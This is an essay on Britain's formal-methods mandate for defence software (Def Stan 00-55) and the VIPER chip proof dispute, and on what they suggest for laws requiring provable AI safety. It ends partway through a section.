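# What Britain's formal methods mandate for defence software implies for requiring provable AI safety

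## The mandate in brief and the question it raises for AI

Defence Standard 00-55 (Def Stan 00-55) is the UK Ministry of Defence's standard for software that people's safety depends on. Its first two issues, published in 1991 and 1997, required suppliers to use formal methods. *The Development and Deployment of Formal Methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2022) defines these as mathematically precise notations for specifying systems and reasoning about them. Suppliers had to state in mathematics what a program must do, and then prove that the program did it. The ministry dropped the requirement in 2005. A standard with the same number is in force today, but its preferred route is for suppliers to follow civilian engineering standards.

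Some researchers now propose a similar rule for advanced AI. Under these proposals, known as guaranteed safe AI, a developer could use a system only with a checkable proof that it meets a safety specification. The proof would hold relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.

If a government put a rule like that into law, what does the one large British attempt to require proof of software suggest would happen?

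Britain's mandate is an imperfect analogy for a law requiring provable AI safety. The Ministry of Defence imposed its standard as a customer, through contracts, so suppliers that disliked the terms could decline the work. An AI law would also reach companies whose customers had never asked for a proof. People also wrote the defence software line by line, whereas developers train AI models on data. The case is still more useful than its age suggests, because the ministry kept the mandate for fourteen years and then tried nearly the opposite kind of rule on the same industry.

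### From the 1989 draft to the present standard

*The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, a history of the standard and its companion on system safety, traces the origins of both to the ministry in the early 1980s. In April 1989, when 00-55 was still unpublished, defence minister Tim Sainsbury told Parliament that consultation would settle how far formal methods would be mandatory, according to Hansard (1989), the official parliamentary record. In another Hansard entry later that month, he said the ministry's policy was to use international standards where it could, but it was writing its own because no adequate one existed for safety-related software in defence equipment.

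The draft, published in May 1989, required formal specification and formal verification of safety-critical software, as Jones and Thomas report. By October, NATO was using the drafts of both standards as source documents for its own guidelines, according to the minister Alan Clark (Hansard, *Safety critical software*, 1989). The Ministry of Defence published interim versions of both standards on 5 April 1991. It published the full version of 00-56, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (1996), on 13 December 1996, and the full version of 00-55, *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997), on 1 August 1997. The full version of 00-55 still required formal methods.

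The ministry changed course with Issue 3 of 00-56, dated 17 December 2004, which was goal-based. Suppliers had to show that a system was safe but could choose how to show it. On 29 April 2005 the ministry declared 00-55 obsolete. Jolliffe's *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014) explains that the ministry expected 00-56 to provide the guidance on software. That did not happen, and the ministry brought 00-55 back in December 2014. *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015), a bulletin from the ministry's procurement arm, DE&S, describes the new text as a set of objectives that suppliers meet by following open standards. The ministry revised 00-55 in April 2016 and published the present text, Issue 5, on 28 July 2021 as *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (Ministry of Defence, 2021). In February 2026 the ministry's code of practice for munitions and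 explosives, *Software and Programmable Hardware* (Ministry of Defence, 2026), still treated Issue 5 as the version to comply with. The gap that Sainsbury described has since closed: the code ranks IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of programmable electronic systems, first in its order of preference among civil standards.

### What a proof covers: a dose limiter

A medicine pump might contain a dose limiter, a small program that receives a requested dose *r* and returns a dose *d*, the smaller of *r* and 50. Both doses are whole numbers of milligrams, zero or greater. If *r* is at most 50, the program sets *d* to *r*; otherwise it sets *d* to 50.

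A formal specification is a statement in mathematical notation of what a system must or must not do. A reasonable one for the limiter has three parts, all of which must hold for every *r*:

- *d* ≤ 50
- *d* ≤ *r*
- *d* = *r* or *d* = 50

The third part rules out a program that always returns 0. Such a program would satisfy the other two parts, but it would be safe only in a narrow sense, because the pump would never deliver any medicine.

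To prove the program correct, a software tool combines it with the specification and generates verification conditions. These are logical formulas, and if all of them are true the program meets its specification. The limiter yields one for each route through the code:

- If *r* ≤ 50, then *r* ≤ 50, and *r* ≤ *r*, and (*r* = *r* or *r* = 50).
- If *r* > 50, then 50 ≤ 50, and 50 ≤ *r*, and (50 = *r* or 50 = 50).

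Both formulas are true for every value of *r*, so the program answers every possible request correctly. Programs in service yield far more of these formulas. Chapman's *Industrial Experience with SPARK* reports about 9,000 for SHOLIS, a shipborne computer system that advises the crew on the safety of helicopter operations.

By contrast, a tester might try requests of 10, 49, 50, 51 and 1,000 and find nothing wrong. But suppose the programmer had stored the request in a space that holds numbers only up to 65,535, so that larger numbers start again from zero. A request of 65,546 would become 10, and the pump would give 10 milligrams instead of the 50 the specification calls for. None of the five tests would reveal this error. Attempting a proof would reveal it, provided the tool modelled the machine's arithmetic correctly, because one of the verification conditions would then be false.

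A computer can test a program this small on every possible input. If *r* is a 32-bit number, there are about 4.3 billion possible requests, and checking a million a second takes roughly 72 minutes. Adding a second input of the same size increases the time to more than half a million years. This is why the Ministry of Defence code of practice warns that most programs are too complex to test completely, and that tests can reveal the bugs present for particular inputs or configurations but cannot show that there are no others. According to Chapman, a proof that a program will never raise certain run-time errors is valid for all input data, which no collection of tests can match.

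If a nurse who means to give 20 micrograms types 20 into the box for milligrams, the limiter returns 20 and the patient gets a thousand times the intended dose. The software still meets its specification, and the proof is still valid, because it covers only the number in the box and not the nurse's intention. The proof would also be valid if 50 milligrams were too much for a child, or if the motor delivered more than the software set.

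The specification gap is the difference between what a formal specification states and what people need the system to do. Engineers can narrow it, for example by having the pump display the unit and ask for confirmation, then proving that no dose goes out without that step, but they cannot show that they have closed it. Barroca and McDermid explain in *Formal Methods* that nobody can be sure a specification is complete, because nobody can know that they have identified every threat to a system or every way it can fail. They are more confident about design and coding, because an existing specification limits what the later work has to get right. Jones and Thomas mention "numerous stories" of machine-checked proofs (proofs whose every step a computer program has checked) that missed what the user wanted to establish. They do not count these stories, but their admission carries some weight because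 both consider formal methods essential to high-quality software.

Proofs also vary in strength. A full formal proof sets out every step, down to the fact that *r* ≤ *r*. A rigorous argument gives the main steps and leaves out the detailed symbol manipulation. For the limiter, the argument might be that a request of 50 or less passes through unchanged and anything larger becomes 50, so the pump never receives an order for more than 50. Most readers would rightly accept that for a two-line program. Barroca and McDermid judged that the rigorous approach kept much of the benefit of formal proof at a much lower cost, and expected large projects to adopt it. But a rigorous argument lacks the mechanical check, and the programmer with the wrap-around fault could have written the same one in good faith. A rule that requires "proof" therefore has to specify which kind, and the cost to suppliers depends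 heavily on the choice.

### How much to ask for, and in what form

Safety engineers use safety integrity levels (SILs) to decide how much effort a safety function needs, so that a flight control gets more than a cabin light. The levels run from 1 to 4 according to how much depends on the function, with 4 the most demanding. Jones and Thomas explain that under IEC 61508, a SIL 4 function that works continuously may have a probability of dangerous failure of no more than 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about one failure in 11,400 years of running. Nobody can watch a system for that long before buying it, and Barroca and McDermid report general agreement that measuring reliability at such levels is impractical.

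This is much of the appeal of proof. Software fails in the same way whenever the conditions for a particular fault arise, rather than wearing out as a switch does. If a proof rules out the fault, no waiting is necessary. Even so, IEC 61508 recommends formal methods at SIL 4 but does not require them. Jones and Thomas write that major European companies have repeatedly blocked attempts to make them mandatory at that level.

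A proof about software is one piece of evidence about a larger system, and a safety case usually brings all the evidence together. The current 00-56, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The pump's safety case might contain the proof of the limiter, but it would also need the medical grounds for choosing 50, measurements of the motor, and trials in which nurses used the keypad. It can also cover the wrong unit, which the proof did not, but only if somebody thought of it.

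A prescriptive rule specifies the methods a supplier must use, such as writing a formal specification of the limiter and proving the code against it. The first two issues of 00-55 were prescriptive. A goal-based rule specifies what the supplier must show, for example that the pump will not overdose a patient, and lets the supplier choose the method. The 2023 text of 00-56 states that it is "not prescriptive" about methods, tools and techniques, and requires suppliers to justify their choice in the safety case.

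Prescriptive standards differ less from safety cases than they seem to. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, suggests thinking of the people who write a prescriptive standard as constructing a generic safety case, with each supplier's documents providing the evidence. On that view, a mandate still relies on the argument that proof makes software safe enough, but a committee has made that argument once for all suppliers, who have little occasion to notice where it doesn't apply to their own software.

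### Four questions for each case

How far the British experience carries over to AI depends on four things, and the answers need not all point the same way.

One issue is readiness. A government can usefully demand a proof only if someone can produce one for a product of realistic size, with tools that exist when the rule takes effect. Proving a dose limiter correct does not show that the same can be done for a program ten thousand times as long.

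The second question is whether suppliers could acquire the necessary skills, and how quickly. A method may work well for its inventors and still be too difficult for a contractor with a delivery date. Jones and Thomas think the most important single difficulty in early industrial projects was probably that so few people in the receiving organisations had a broad knowledge of the theory. A short course in one notation did not make up for this.

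The third is coverage, or whether the part that engineers can prove includes the part that matters. The Ministry of Defence's interim standard, *Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment* (1991), covered only the development of safety-critical software, not the safety of the whole system. For a pump, the nurse and the motor fall outside that scope. For an AI system that gives advice or acts on someone's behalf, much of the possible harm may fall outside it too, in what people wanted and what they did with the result.

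The last issue is the form of the rule, on which the ministry changed its mind. If the rule requires proof, suppliers know exactly what to deliver, but those with good evidence of another kind are excluded. Requiring a reasoned argument instead allows them to qualify, but the skills problem remains. Hamilton (2005), in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, welcomed the flexibility of the goal-based 00-56, especially for systems with off-the-shelf components, but expected that both suppliers and buyers would have to learn how to develop and justify safety claims. The buyer or regulator also has to be able to tell whether an argument is sound or merely well written.

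## The 1991 standard: what it demanded and whether suppliers could meet it

The interim standard of April 1991 required suppliers of safety-critical software to write a formal specification, but let them use a rigorous argument instead of a full proof to show that the software matched it. *Formal Methods in the Development of Safety Critical Software Systems* (Williams, 1992), a survey for the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, summarised what the ministry wanted at each stage.

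### From English to machine code

Suppliers specified the software twice, once in English and once in mathematics. English is not exact enough for anyone to prove that the two versions agree, so the ministry asked instead for a technique such as prototyping or "animation", in which engineers run the mathematical version on sample cases so that people who know the job can object to the results. For the dose limiter, an engineer might enter a request for 80 milligrams and show a nurse the answer, 50. The nurse might say that the pump should refuse such a request and sound an alarm. The team would then need a different specification, but it would have found this out before writing any code.

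The supplier then had to write the design, also in formal notation, and verify it against the specification. A design settles details that a specification leaves open. For example, the pump's designers might have one component read the keypad and pass a number to a second, which applies the limit. They would have to show that the two together never do anything the specification forbids, and then check the code against the design. If the code does only what the design allows, and the design allows only what the specification allows, the code meets the specification.

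Williams reports that suppliers could choose to verify the design by "formal proof of correctness or rigorous arguments", and describes the check on the code as similar. Barroca and McDermid, writing at about the same time, thought full proof was worth the expense only where a failure would have very serious consequences, and only with proper tools. Outside universities, they found the main examples of program proof in American computer security work.

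Finally, suppliers had to use an approved, validated compiler to translate the code into machine instructions. Approval is weaker than proof, and Williams points out that a complete proof would also have to cover the compiler, the operating system and the hardware.

### Banned practices and testing

The draft of May 1989 had gone further and banned some ordinary programming practices. Wallace, Kuhn and Cherniavsky (1991), in *Proceedings of the Workshop on High Integrity Software*, give interrupts, floating-point arithmetic and dynamic memory allocation as examples. They report that a group convened by the US standards agency NIST examined the bans in January 1991 and did not think the practices inherently dangerous. The ministry had banned them because code that uses them is hard to assess.

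An assessor would dislike these features because they make a program harder to verify. An interrupt lets an outside signal, such as an alarm from the pump's motor, halt a program partway through, so an argument about the program has to hold for every moment at which that could happen. Floating-point arithmetic rounds its results. In the usual 64-bit form, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0 instead of 1, so a proof that relies on ordinary algebra can be wrong. A program that allocates memory during execution may run out of it.

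The draft would in effect have limited software to what the methods could handle. Nobody in the NIST group believed that every use of a banned practice was unsafe, and the members expected some unsafe uses to become safe as technology improved. They preferred to call these practices "controlled", meaning that they raise the risk when programmers use them inappropriately. They noted that the Institution of Electrical Engineers (IEE), a British professional body, and others had expressed the same view in comments on the draft. The ministry yielded and relaxed the restrictions in the interim standard. A rule for AI could likewise forbid model designs that nobody can analyse, but it would probably meet the same objection.

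The ministry expected testing as well as proof. Its guidance volume, *DEFSTAN 00-55(PT2)/1(1991)*, followed the chapter on formal arguments with one on dynamic testing, which means running the program. Even this familiar activity raised doubts about readiness. Ould's *Testing* (March 1991), subtitled "a challenge to method and tool developers", compared the testing that the draft called for with what was then possible.

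### The people who checked the work

The guidance had separate chapters for the design team, the verification and validation team and the independent safety auditor. The verification and validation team checked the design team's software, which under this standard meant being able to follow a formal specification and find the weak step in someone else's argument. Keeping these two teams apart makes sense because, as Barroca and McDermid argue, confidence in a system grows with the number of independent ways people have reached compatible understandings of it. A designer who checks her own argument is likely to repeat her original mistake.

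The auditor stood outside both teams. A later issue of the companion standard, 00-56, defined the auditor as a person or team "from an independent organisation" who gives assurance that safety activities follow the plan, are carried out effectively and produce correct and valid results. Guidance from the IET, the IEE's successor, repeats this definition. The role covers more than paperwork, since someone who can't read a proof can confirm that it exists but not that it is valid. Practice has varied, however. According to the IET, the auditor in the ministry's nuclear work looks only at processes, and others make the independent assessment.

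The process ended with a signed safety certificate. The guidance covered certification and acceptance into service in one chapter, before the chapters on production and use. By then the supplier also needed a safety plan, safety reviews and a safety records log. Much of the standard was therefore ordinary engineering management, which a contractor could adopt without knowing any logic.

### What changed in 1997

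The full 1997 version extended the 1991 standard from "safety critical" to "safety related" software and added a section on differing safety integrity levels, as the contents list of the Ministry of Defence's *DEFSTAN 00-55(PT1)/2(1997)* shows. It kept the separate roles and the certificate.

According to Escher Technologies' *Software Development and Verification to UK Defence Standard 00-56 with Formal Methods*, the 1997 issue made formal specification mandatory at SIL 3 and SIL 4, and semantic analysis mandatory at SIL 4. At lower levels suppliers could omit other techniques if they justified the omission, so a SIL 2 supplier could avoid some work that a SIL 4 supplier had to do. The 1997 issue covered more software than the 1991 standard but required less for the less critical software.

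Escher sells formal verification tools, and LDRA sells testing tools. LDRA's *Testing safety-critical software for the Def Stan 00-55 standard* describes more of the clauses. Static analysis, the examination of code without running it, included tracing the routes through a program and the flow of data along them. Dynamic testing covered single units, units joined together, and the complete system. Another clause covered checking the machine code itself, which helps with the compiler problem.

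LDRA's leaflet also shows how much room for interpretation a detailed rule can leave. The company describes semantic analysis as showing that code behaves as the programming language's definitions require. The standard put this requirement under static analysis, but LDRA proposed to meet it by running the program, arguing that any static investigation "must be at best approximate". This argument is nearly the opposite of the case for proof. The leaflet doesn't record whether an auditor ever accepted this approach.

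### The consultation of 1989 to 1991

In October 1989 the minister Alan Clark told Parliament that the ministry had sent the draft standards out for comment across the United Kingdom and abroad, and described them as meeting "the needs of the late 1990s" (Hansard). Brown, who worked in the ministry's procurement arm, made its case publicly in *Rationale for the development of the UK defence standards* (1990). He argued that changes in procurement and technology would force new ways of certifying software within a few years.

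By Clark's description, the ministry was writing the standard for the industry it expected to have in eight or ten years. Anyone who drafts a proof requirement for AI also has to choose whether to write it for the tools that exist or the tools they expect.

Suppliers' own written comments on the draft have not been found, so their reasons are known mostly second-hand. The fullest study from the time is Margaret Tierney's 1991 history of the two standards, *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*. Tierney calls the draft's release controversial and finds that 00-55 had become an important forum for the fears and hopes of British safety-critical software engineers. She found that most of the argument concerned the integral role the standard gave to formal methods. She treats this as partly a dispute about software engineering itself, and asks how far the standards fitted the profession's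 emerging view of where formal methods belonged. Some of the controversy may therefore have had little to do with whether contractors could produce the required proofs.

After two years of criticism, the ministry relaxed the coding bans in the revised text and dropped a list of eight approved methods. According to Williams, the draft had named VDM, OBJ, Z, HOL, CCS, CSP, temporal logic and LOTOS. These methods suited different problems. Z and VDM describe a program's data and the operations on it, while CCS and CSP describe processes that run side by side and exchange messages. Without the list, suppliers still had to meet the standard's central demand that they use a formal method, but they were freer to choose one that suited the product.

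#### Were the objectors right?

Peter Amey, who was at the launch of the interim standard, thought industry's hostility unreasonable. In *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, a keynote address to safety engineers, Amey (2004) recalled industry representatives queuing up at the ministry's Malvern laboratory to explain that the standard would not work and that nobody should even try it. None of them, he said, suggested an alternative. He put this down to a "guru effect", in which companies depended on a few gifted people who could get results from poor methods, and managers asked those same people whether to change the methods.

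Amey worked for Praxis Critical Systems, whose business depended on formal methods, and was recalling events from more than a decade earlier. The guru effect is his conjecture, supported only by its plausibility. But his memory of the mood fits Tierney's account. He also remembered the same hostility towards Ada, a programming language that the US Department of Defense had commissioned, and towards the ministry's use of static analysis. If the industry disliked every change of this kind, its dislike of 00-55 is weak evidence about proof in particular.

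Sources with less at stake provide better evidence. By April 1992, a year after the interim standard came out, Williams could cite a series of studies, paid for by the ministry, which indicated that proofs of correctness were expensive and that the techniques might not be mature enough. He concluded that proof might not be ready for inclusion in standards for safety-critical software. The techniques were weakest on timing and concurrency (several activities running at once), and control systems depend on both. One estimate from 1990 put the verification of a concurrent system in a real programming language as much as ten years away, or about 2000, which was slightly too late for a standard aimed at the late 1990s.

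Civil aviation regulators and manufacturers were more cautious over the same period. Their software standard, DO-178B, left formal methods as an optional alternative. Victor Carreno (1993), a NASA researcher answering a question about 00-55 on a mailing list, quoted the standard's explanation that such methods were either not mature enough or of limited use.

The objections to formal specification were weaker. Rolls-Royce and Associates had written protection software for nuclear reactors in much the way that the ministry later demanded. Its engineers wrote the requirements in English and then in VDM, animated the specification, coded in a restricted form of Pascal, and checked the result by static analysis, proof and testing. Only the design was less formal than 00-55 would require. Williams reports that this approach added nothing to the project's cost or duration, because extra effort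 on the specification saved rework later. The engineers also estimated that formal specifications and proofs could have prevented 75% of the specification errors that had forced changes after integration. This is one company's opinion of its own work, but the company was British, its software was at least as critical as most of what the ministry bought, and it had reported much of this by 1988.

The industry was largely right about full proof as things stood in 1991, but wrong to dismiss the whole standard. The ministry's text demanded less proof than its reputation suggests, since it insisted on the specification but accepted an outline of the proof.

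### How many people could do it

We could answer much of the skills question if we knew how many engineers British suppliers trained because of the standard and how many contracts invoked it. We have found neither figure, nor the length of a typical course.

IBM's experience gives some evidence about what the training had to contain. Staff at its British laboratory took courses in software engineering, set theory and Z before using Z to specify parts of CICS, a large commercial software product. Williams reports that they wrote 39,000 of the release's 268,000 lines this way, and another 11,000 partly this way. The developers estimated a 9% saving on the 39,000 lines. But IBM did no proofs at that stage, so the courses prepared staff for specification, the easier half of what 00-55 required. Williams thought most working software engineers could learn to read and write formal specifications,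 but that proof would probably need more advanced training.

Rolls-Royce and Associates found that it had to teach the underlying mathematics alongside the notation. This agrees with Jones and Thomas's later view that a short course in one notation was not enough. According to Williams, undergraduate degrees didn't usually provide enough training either.

The tools did little to make up for inexperience. Williams wrote that software support for formal methods was in its infancy and that most tools were research prototypes, although a few theorem provers had handled projects of realistic size. Engineers had trouble even printing the symbols. The independence rules also raised the number of people a project needed, because the designer, checker and auditor had to be different people who all understood the same notation.

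When suppliers lack a skill, buyers are quoted higher prices. Amey knew of an organisation that wrote a Z specification for a system and offered it to possible contractors, most of whom wanted extra money to work from it. He thought them foolish, since a customer who can state exactly what it wants is an unusually good one. But they may have been rational if they had nobody who could read Z. Amey didn't date the episode, but if it was recent when he spoke in 2004, the mandate had not made Z familiar to contractors after thirteen years.

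There is little evidence of contracts under the standard. SHOLIS, the naval helicopter system, was the first project to attempt all the requirements. Escher quotes an engineer at General Dynamics UK who needed to meet 00-55 at SIL 4. LDRA names 34 customers, including BAE Systems, Rolls-Royce and Westland Helicopters, but a company could buy a testing tool without holding a contract under the standard. Bradley (1993), in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, told a meeting of Z users that the standard mandated formal methods across a large and influential part of British industry, but that describes only its reach on paper. Without a count of contracts, nobody can say whether suppliers failed to acquire the skills or were seldom asked for them.

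The ministry was more careful with the companion standard, 00-56. Geary's *Safety Management* (1991), an article in the *Journal of Naval Engineering*, reports that 00-56 was based on a large contractor's existing procedures, and that its first draft was tried on live projects and revised using the lessons. No account of a similar trial for 00-55 has come to light. The NIST workshop recommended that any new American standard be tried on a realistic product at a typical company, with a record of what each method cost. Its members warned that some requirements might be hard to carry out or too expensive. Such a trial of 00-55 would have supplied several of the missing numbers before the standard took effect.

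### A buyer's rule

As a customer, the ministry could write 00-55 into a contract or leave it out. According to Hansard, Sainsbury told Parliament in April 1989 that the consultation would also settle how far the ministry would apply the standard in defence contracts. The current 00-56 still carries a notice that the ministry devised it solely for itself and its contractors to use in ministry contracts.

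Civil nuclear power worked differently because a regulator separate from the customer decided whether a reactor could operate. In June 1989 an MP asked whether the government would extend 00-55 to the reactors planned at Sizewell and Hinkley Point. The minister, Michael Spicer, replied that the standard was still in development and that the reactors could not operate without the approval of the nuclear installations inspectorate (Hansard, 1989). The inspectorate could refuse permission whatever the supplier and the customer had agreed.

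A buyer pays for the proofs it demands through the contract price, so the ministry had a reason to ask for proof only where it expected the benefit to justify the cost. It also had a reason to drop the requirement when a project ran late or over budget. A regulator doesn't pay for the proofs, so it can insist on them for longer, but it also has less reason to avoid demanding proofs that aren't worth the cost. A law requiring provable AI would put the government in the regulator's position, so what the ministry was willing to pay for would be only a rough guide.

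According to the IET's guidance, an independent safety auditor can demand access to other companies only if their contracts provide for it. Without such a clause in a subcontract, the auditor could not insist on seeing the subcontractor's work, even if much of the safety argument depended on it.

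## The VIPER microprocessor: a dispute over what counts as proved

In January 1991, three months before the interim 00-55 came out, a small English company called Charter Technologies sued the Ministry of Defence over a claim of mathematical proof for the ministry's VIPER microprocessor. Charter sold software tools for VIPER. John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott had designed the chip at the ministry's laboratory in Malvern, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), for uses such as aircraft and nuclear reactors. RSRE had presented the chip as formally verified.

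The claim mattered because officials were already thinking about compulsory proof. MacKenzie reports in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that a Cabinet Office advisory council suggested in 1986 that proof should eventually be mandatory for any system whose failure could kill more than ten people. VIPER seemed to show that industry could meet such a rule. But it was also an easy case, because the chip had few instructions, allowed no interrupts in the usual sense, and stopped if it detected an error. Avra Cohn, the Cambridge computer scientist who did the machine-checked part of the work, writes in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that this simplicity made the design open to formal analysis.

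### Four descriptions of one chip

Directly proving that the circuit carried out its instructions correctly was not feasible in the 1980s, even for a chip this simple. The team therefore wrote four descriptions of VIPER, each more detailed than the last, and planned to prove that each one matched the one before it.

- The top-level specification gives the effect of each instruction on the memory and on the registers, the small stores that hold the numbers in use. For an addition, it gives the state before and the state after, with nothing in between.
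- The major-state machine divides each instruction into phases, such as fetching it from memory and doing the arithmetic.
- The block model describes the main components, such as the arithmetic unit, and the signals that pass between them.
- The gate-level design lists the individual logic gates, in enough detail to control the equipment used in making the chip.

Every link in VIPER's chain of proof had to hold, as in the chain from specification to code that 00-55 required. NASA commissioned Computational Logic, a Texas company, to check each link, and Brock and Hunt (1991) went through them one at a time in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*.

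| Link | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major state | Cullyer's proof by hand | Invalid, because the major-state description contained errors |
| Top level to major state | Cohn's machine-checked proof | Complete, once she had corrected the errors |
| Major state to block model | None | Cohn abandoned this link and tried to connect the block model to the top level directly |
| Top level to block model | Cohn's machine-checked proof | Unfinished |
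| Block model to gates | Simulation by RSRE | No proof that the tests covered every case |

Unlike ordinary testing, the simulation could cover several cases with one test. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If one input is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so an engineer can mark the other input "unknown" and test both cases together. A few thousand carefully chosen tests of this kind could cover every possible input, which would be as good as a proof. RSRE called this "intelligent exhaustion" and used more than 6,000 test patterns, but Brock and Hunt found that nobody had proved the patterns covered every possible input.

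The method was impractical for arithmetic because the number of patterns needed to check an adder roughly doubles with each extra bit. So RSRE checked the 32-bit arithmetic unit as eight 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering argument for the logic that joined them. The simulations also used a different language from the higher-level specifications, and no proof connected the two.

Some of these gaps could be repaired. In a foreword to the review, Kershaw wrote that the old method depended too much on human diligence, and that RSRE had repeated the low-level check in August 1989 with a new tool. About five years after the chip went on the market, Wong completed a machine-checked proof that two descriptions of the arithmetic unit were equivalent (*Formal verification of VIPER's ALU*, 1993).

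### What Cohn proved and what she refused to claim

Cullyer's hand proof of the first link took three weeks. Cohn's version in HOL, a program that builds proofs from small steps of logic, took six person-months and more than a million steps. The extra work exposed mistakes. In the major-state description, for example, the processor checked whether an instruction was legal using the previous instruction instead of the one it had just fetched. The chips did not have this fault, but Cullyer, who knew the design as well as anyone, had written a proof of something false. This is only one case, but it is evidence against relying on hand proofs that no program has checked.

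Cohn's completed proof also did not examine whether the arithmetic unit added correctly, because both descriptions represented the unit by the same formula. That question arose only with the block model, where her partial proof reached more than seven million steps. She worked out what the block model did for every instruction, but did not prove that this matched the top-level specification. For addition, both keep the last 32 bits of the sum, but the top-level specification produces a 34-bit sum and the block model a 33-bit one. A person can see that the results should agree, but HOL had no library of theorems about strings of bits from which to prove it.

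Her report of May 1988, *Correctness properties of the Viper block model*, called this proof "partially completed". The advertising was less careful. Cohn found the same sentence in a Charter brochure of December 1987 and on a form for an RSRE symposium. It credited VIPER with a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". Another company stated in a promotional article that the gate-level design had been proven to conform. Cohn wrote that this could be called a false claim, depending on what "proven" meant.

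She also argued that even if every link were finished, the proof would leave the specification gap open, along with a similar gap between the circuit's description and the physical chip, because any description can be wrong. Her own first formal version of the block diagram had two line names swapped. She deduced plausible results from it before noticing the mistake, which she found only through unsystematic inspection.

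Cohn therefore wanted anyone who called a system "verified" to state which descriptions the proof connected, which behaviour they left out, and what the proof assumed. VIPER's top-level specification left out resetting the chip and a safety feature that stopped it when the memory failed to respond. She also guessed, while disclaiming any expertise in reliability, that this abstract kind of correctness still contributed relatively little to the reliability of real systems.

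### The outside review

Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified", although RSRE had simulated it extensively and checked it informally. They also found a weakness that finishing the proofs would not have fixed. The top-level specification defined addition as an operation on strings of bits but did not define how those strings represented positive and negative numbers, so a programmer could not have used it to prove that a program adding 2 and −3 would give −1.

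Computational Logic was developing a proved processor of its own, so it had some interest in finding fault. But MacKenzie reports that Cullyer repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margins of a draft, and Cohn had reached much the same conclusion on an RSRE-funded project. Kershaw accepted that work remained. He said the team's confidence in the chip came from careful but informal argument, simulation and tests.

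Martyn Thomas, head of the software company Praxis, defended a looser use of the word "proof". He argued that if it can mean only a formal proof made with a theorem prover, most of mathematics is unproven. An older argument supported him. In 1979 three American computer scientists, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, pointed out that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, reuse it and look for flaws, and that nobody will do this for a long mechanical verification. MacKenzie (1996), in *Proof and the computer*, suggests that the two conceptions of proof rest on the authority of different disciplines, formal proof on logic and rigorous argument on mathematics. Honest experts from the two disciplines could have disagreed in court.

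Thomas was right about mathematics, but his argument does not show that VIPER was proved. The RSRE team looked through Cohn's results for the block model and found no obvious errors. But Cohn described the additions, subtractions and comparisons as neither obviously correct nor obviously incorrect, and a mathematician would not call a proof in that state finished.

### How the lawsuit ended

Charter signed its contract with the ministry in 1988 and marketed VIPER actively. Sales were poor, for reasons that had little to do with the proof. Potential users preferred chips whose faults they already knew, VIPER was too slow and simple for many jobs, and government policy prevented the ministry from making its use compulsory. By MacKenzie's count, one defence project and one civil user had adopted it by the time of the lawsuit. The civil user was building signals for Australian railway crossings.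 In July 1990, according to a press report that Windley (1990) passed on by email, that user was threatening legal action, including against Charter, over the claims made for the chip.

Charter then took the ministry to the High Court. One of its allegations was that describing VIPER as proved amounted to misrepresentation. The ministry contested the case vigorously, and Charter went into liquidation before it was heard, so no court ruled on the meaning of proof. *Computers and the Sociology of Mathematical Proof* (MacKenzie, 2006) cites an email of 5 June 1991 headed "VIPER Lawsuit withdrawn".

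MacKenzie thinks the judges would have had to rule on questions that had until then been left to logicians. They might instead have decided the case on narrower grounds, such as how far Charter had relied on the claim, which its own brochure had repeated, or whether the proof had anything to do with the poor sales.

In May 1991, while the case was pending, the MP Tam Dalyell asked whether the ministry would accept full responsibility if errors in VIPER's design caused deaths or injuries when the chip was used in the ministry's own safety-critical systems. The minister, Kenneth Carlisle, replied that there was "debate among theoreticians" about how far the chip was proved, but that nobody had found an error in its design (Hansard (1991)). He said that any question of responsibility would depend on "the relevant legal considerations", and that the ministry was not using VIPER in any safety-critical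 system it controlled.

### What a law would have to define

A law requiring proof of AI systems would make this argument much more common, because the right to sell a product would depend on its outcome. Suppose a company trains a neural network to set the doses on a medicine pump and announces that "this controller is proved safe". The company uses "safe" to mean that the drug concentration in the patient's blood never exceeds a fixed limit.

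#### Which description the proof covers

The company may have proved a property of an idealised network that calculates with exact numbers, connected to equations for how a body clears the drug. Or it may have proved the same property of the pump's actual program, which rounds its numbers. The second claim is stronger and takes more work to prove. Neither claim covers a patient whose body clears the drug more slowly than the equations allow.

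Under Cohn's conditions, the announcement would have to read something like "In our model of the patient, if the sensor works and nobody restarts the pump during treatment, the program keeps the concentration below the limit." A statute could require such wording, which companies may not volunteer. In October 2025 Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* announced a project to verify "all of the core RV-64 chips" in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, using the proof checker Lean. Seven months later Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, had to explain that the work established strong properties for certain parts of the system.

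#### Which logic and checker count

If the law names a checker, "proved safe" means that this program accepts the proof, given a list of assumptions. MacKenzie expected future disputes about the rules of logic themselves. One such dispute could concern the law of the excluded middle, which says that either a statement or its negation must be true. This rule allows a proof that something exists without a way to find it, so the company might prove that a safe dose exists for every patient without showing how to calculate one. HOL uses the rule, but MacKenzie knew of nobody who had objected to a computer-system proof on that ground. A regulator could probably settle such a dispute by naming an accepted logic.

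Another rule, used in nearly all automated provers, could cause more trouble in practice: anything follows from a contradiction. If the company's model assumes in one place that patients weigh at least 40 kilograms and in another that they weigh less than 35, a checker will accept a proof that the controller is safe and also a proof that it is lethal. The law should also require evidence that the assumptions can all be true together, such as the figures for one possible patient who satisfies them.

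Cohn described a plan for a standard proof format, so that one group could check another's proofs with its own software. A regulator could then avoid relying on the company's checker, though it would still have to trust its own checker, including for very large proofs written by AI.

#### Whether a rigorous argument is enough

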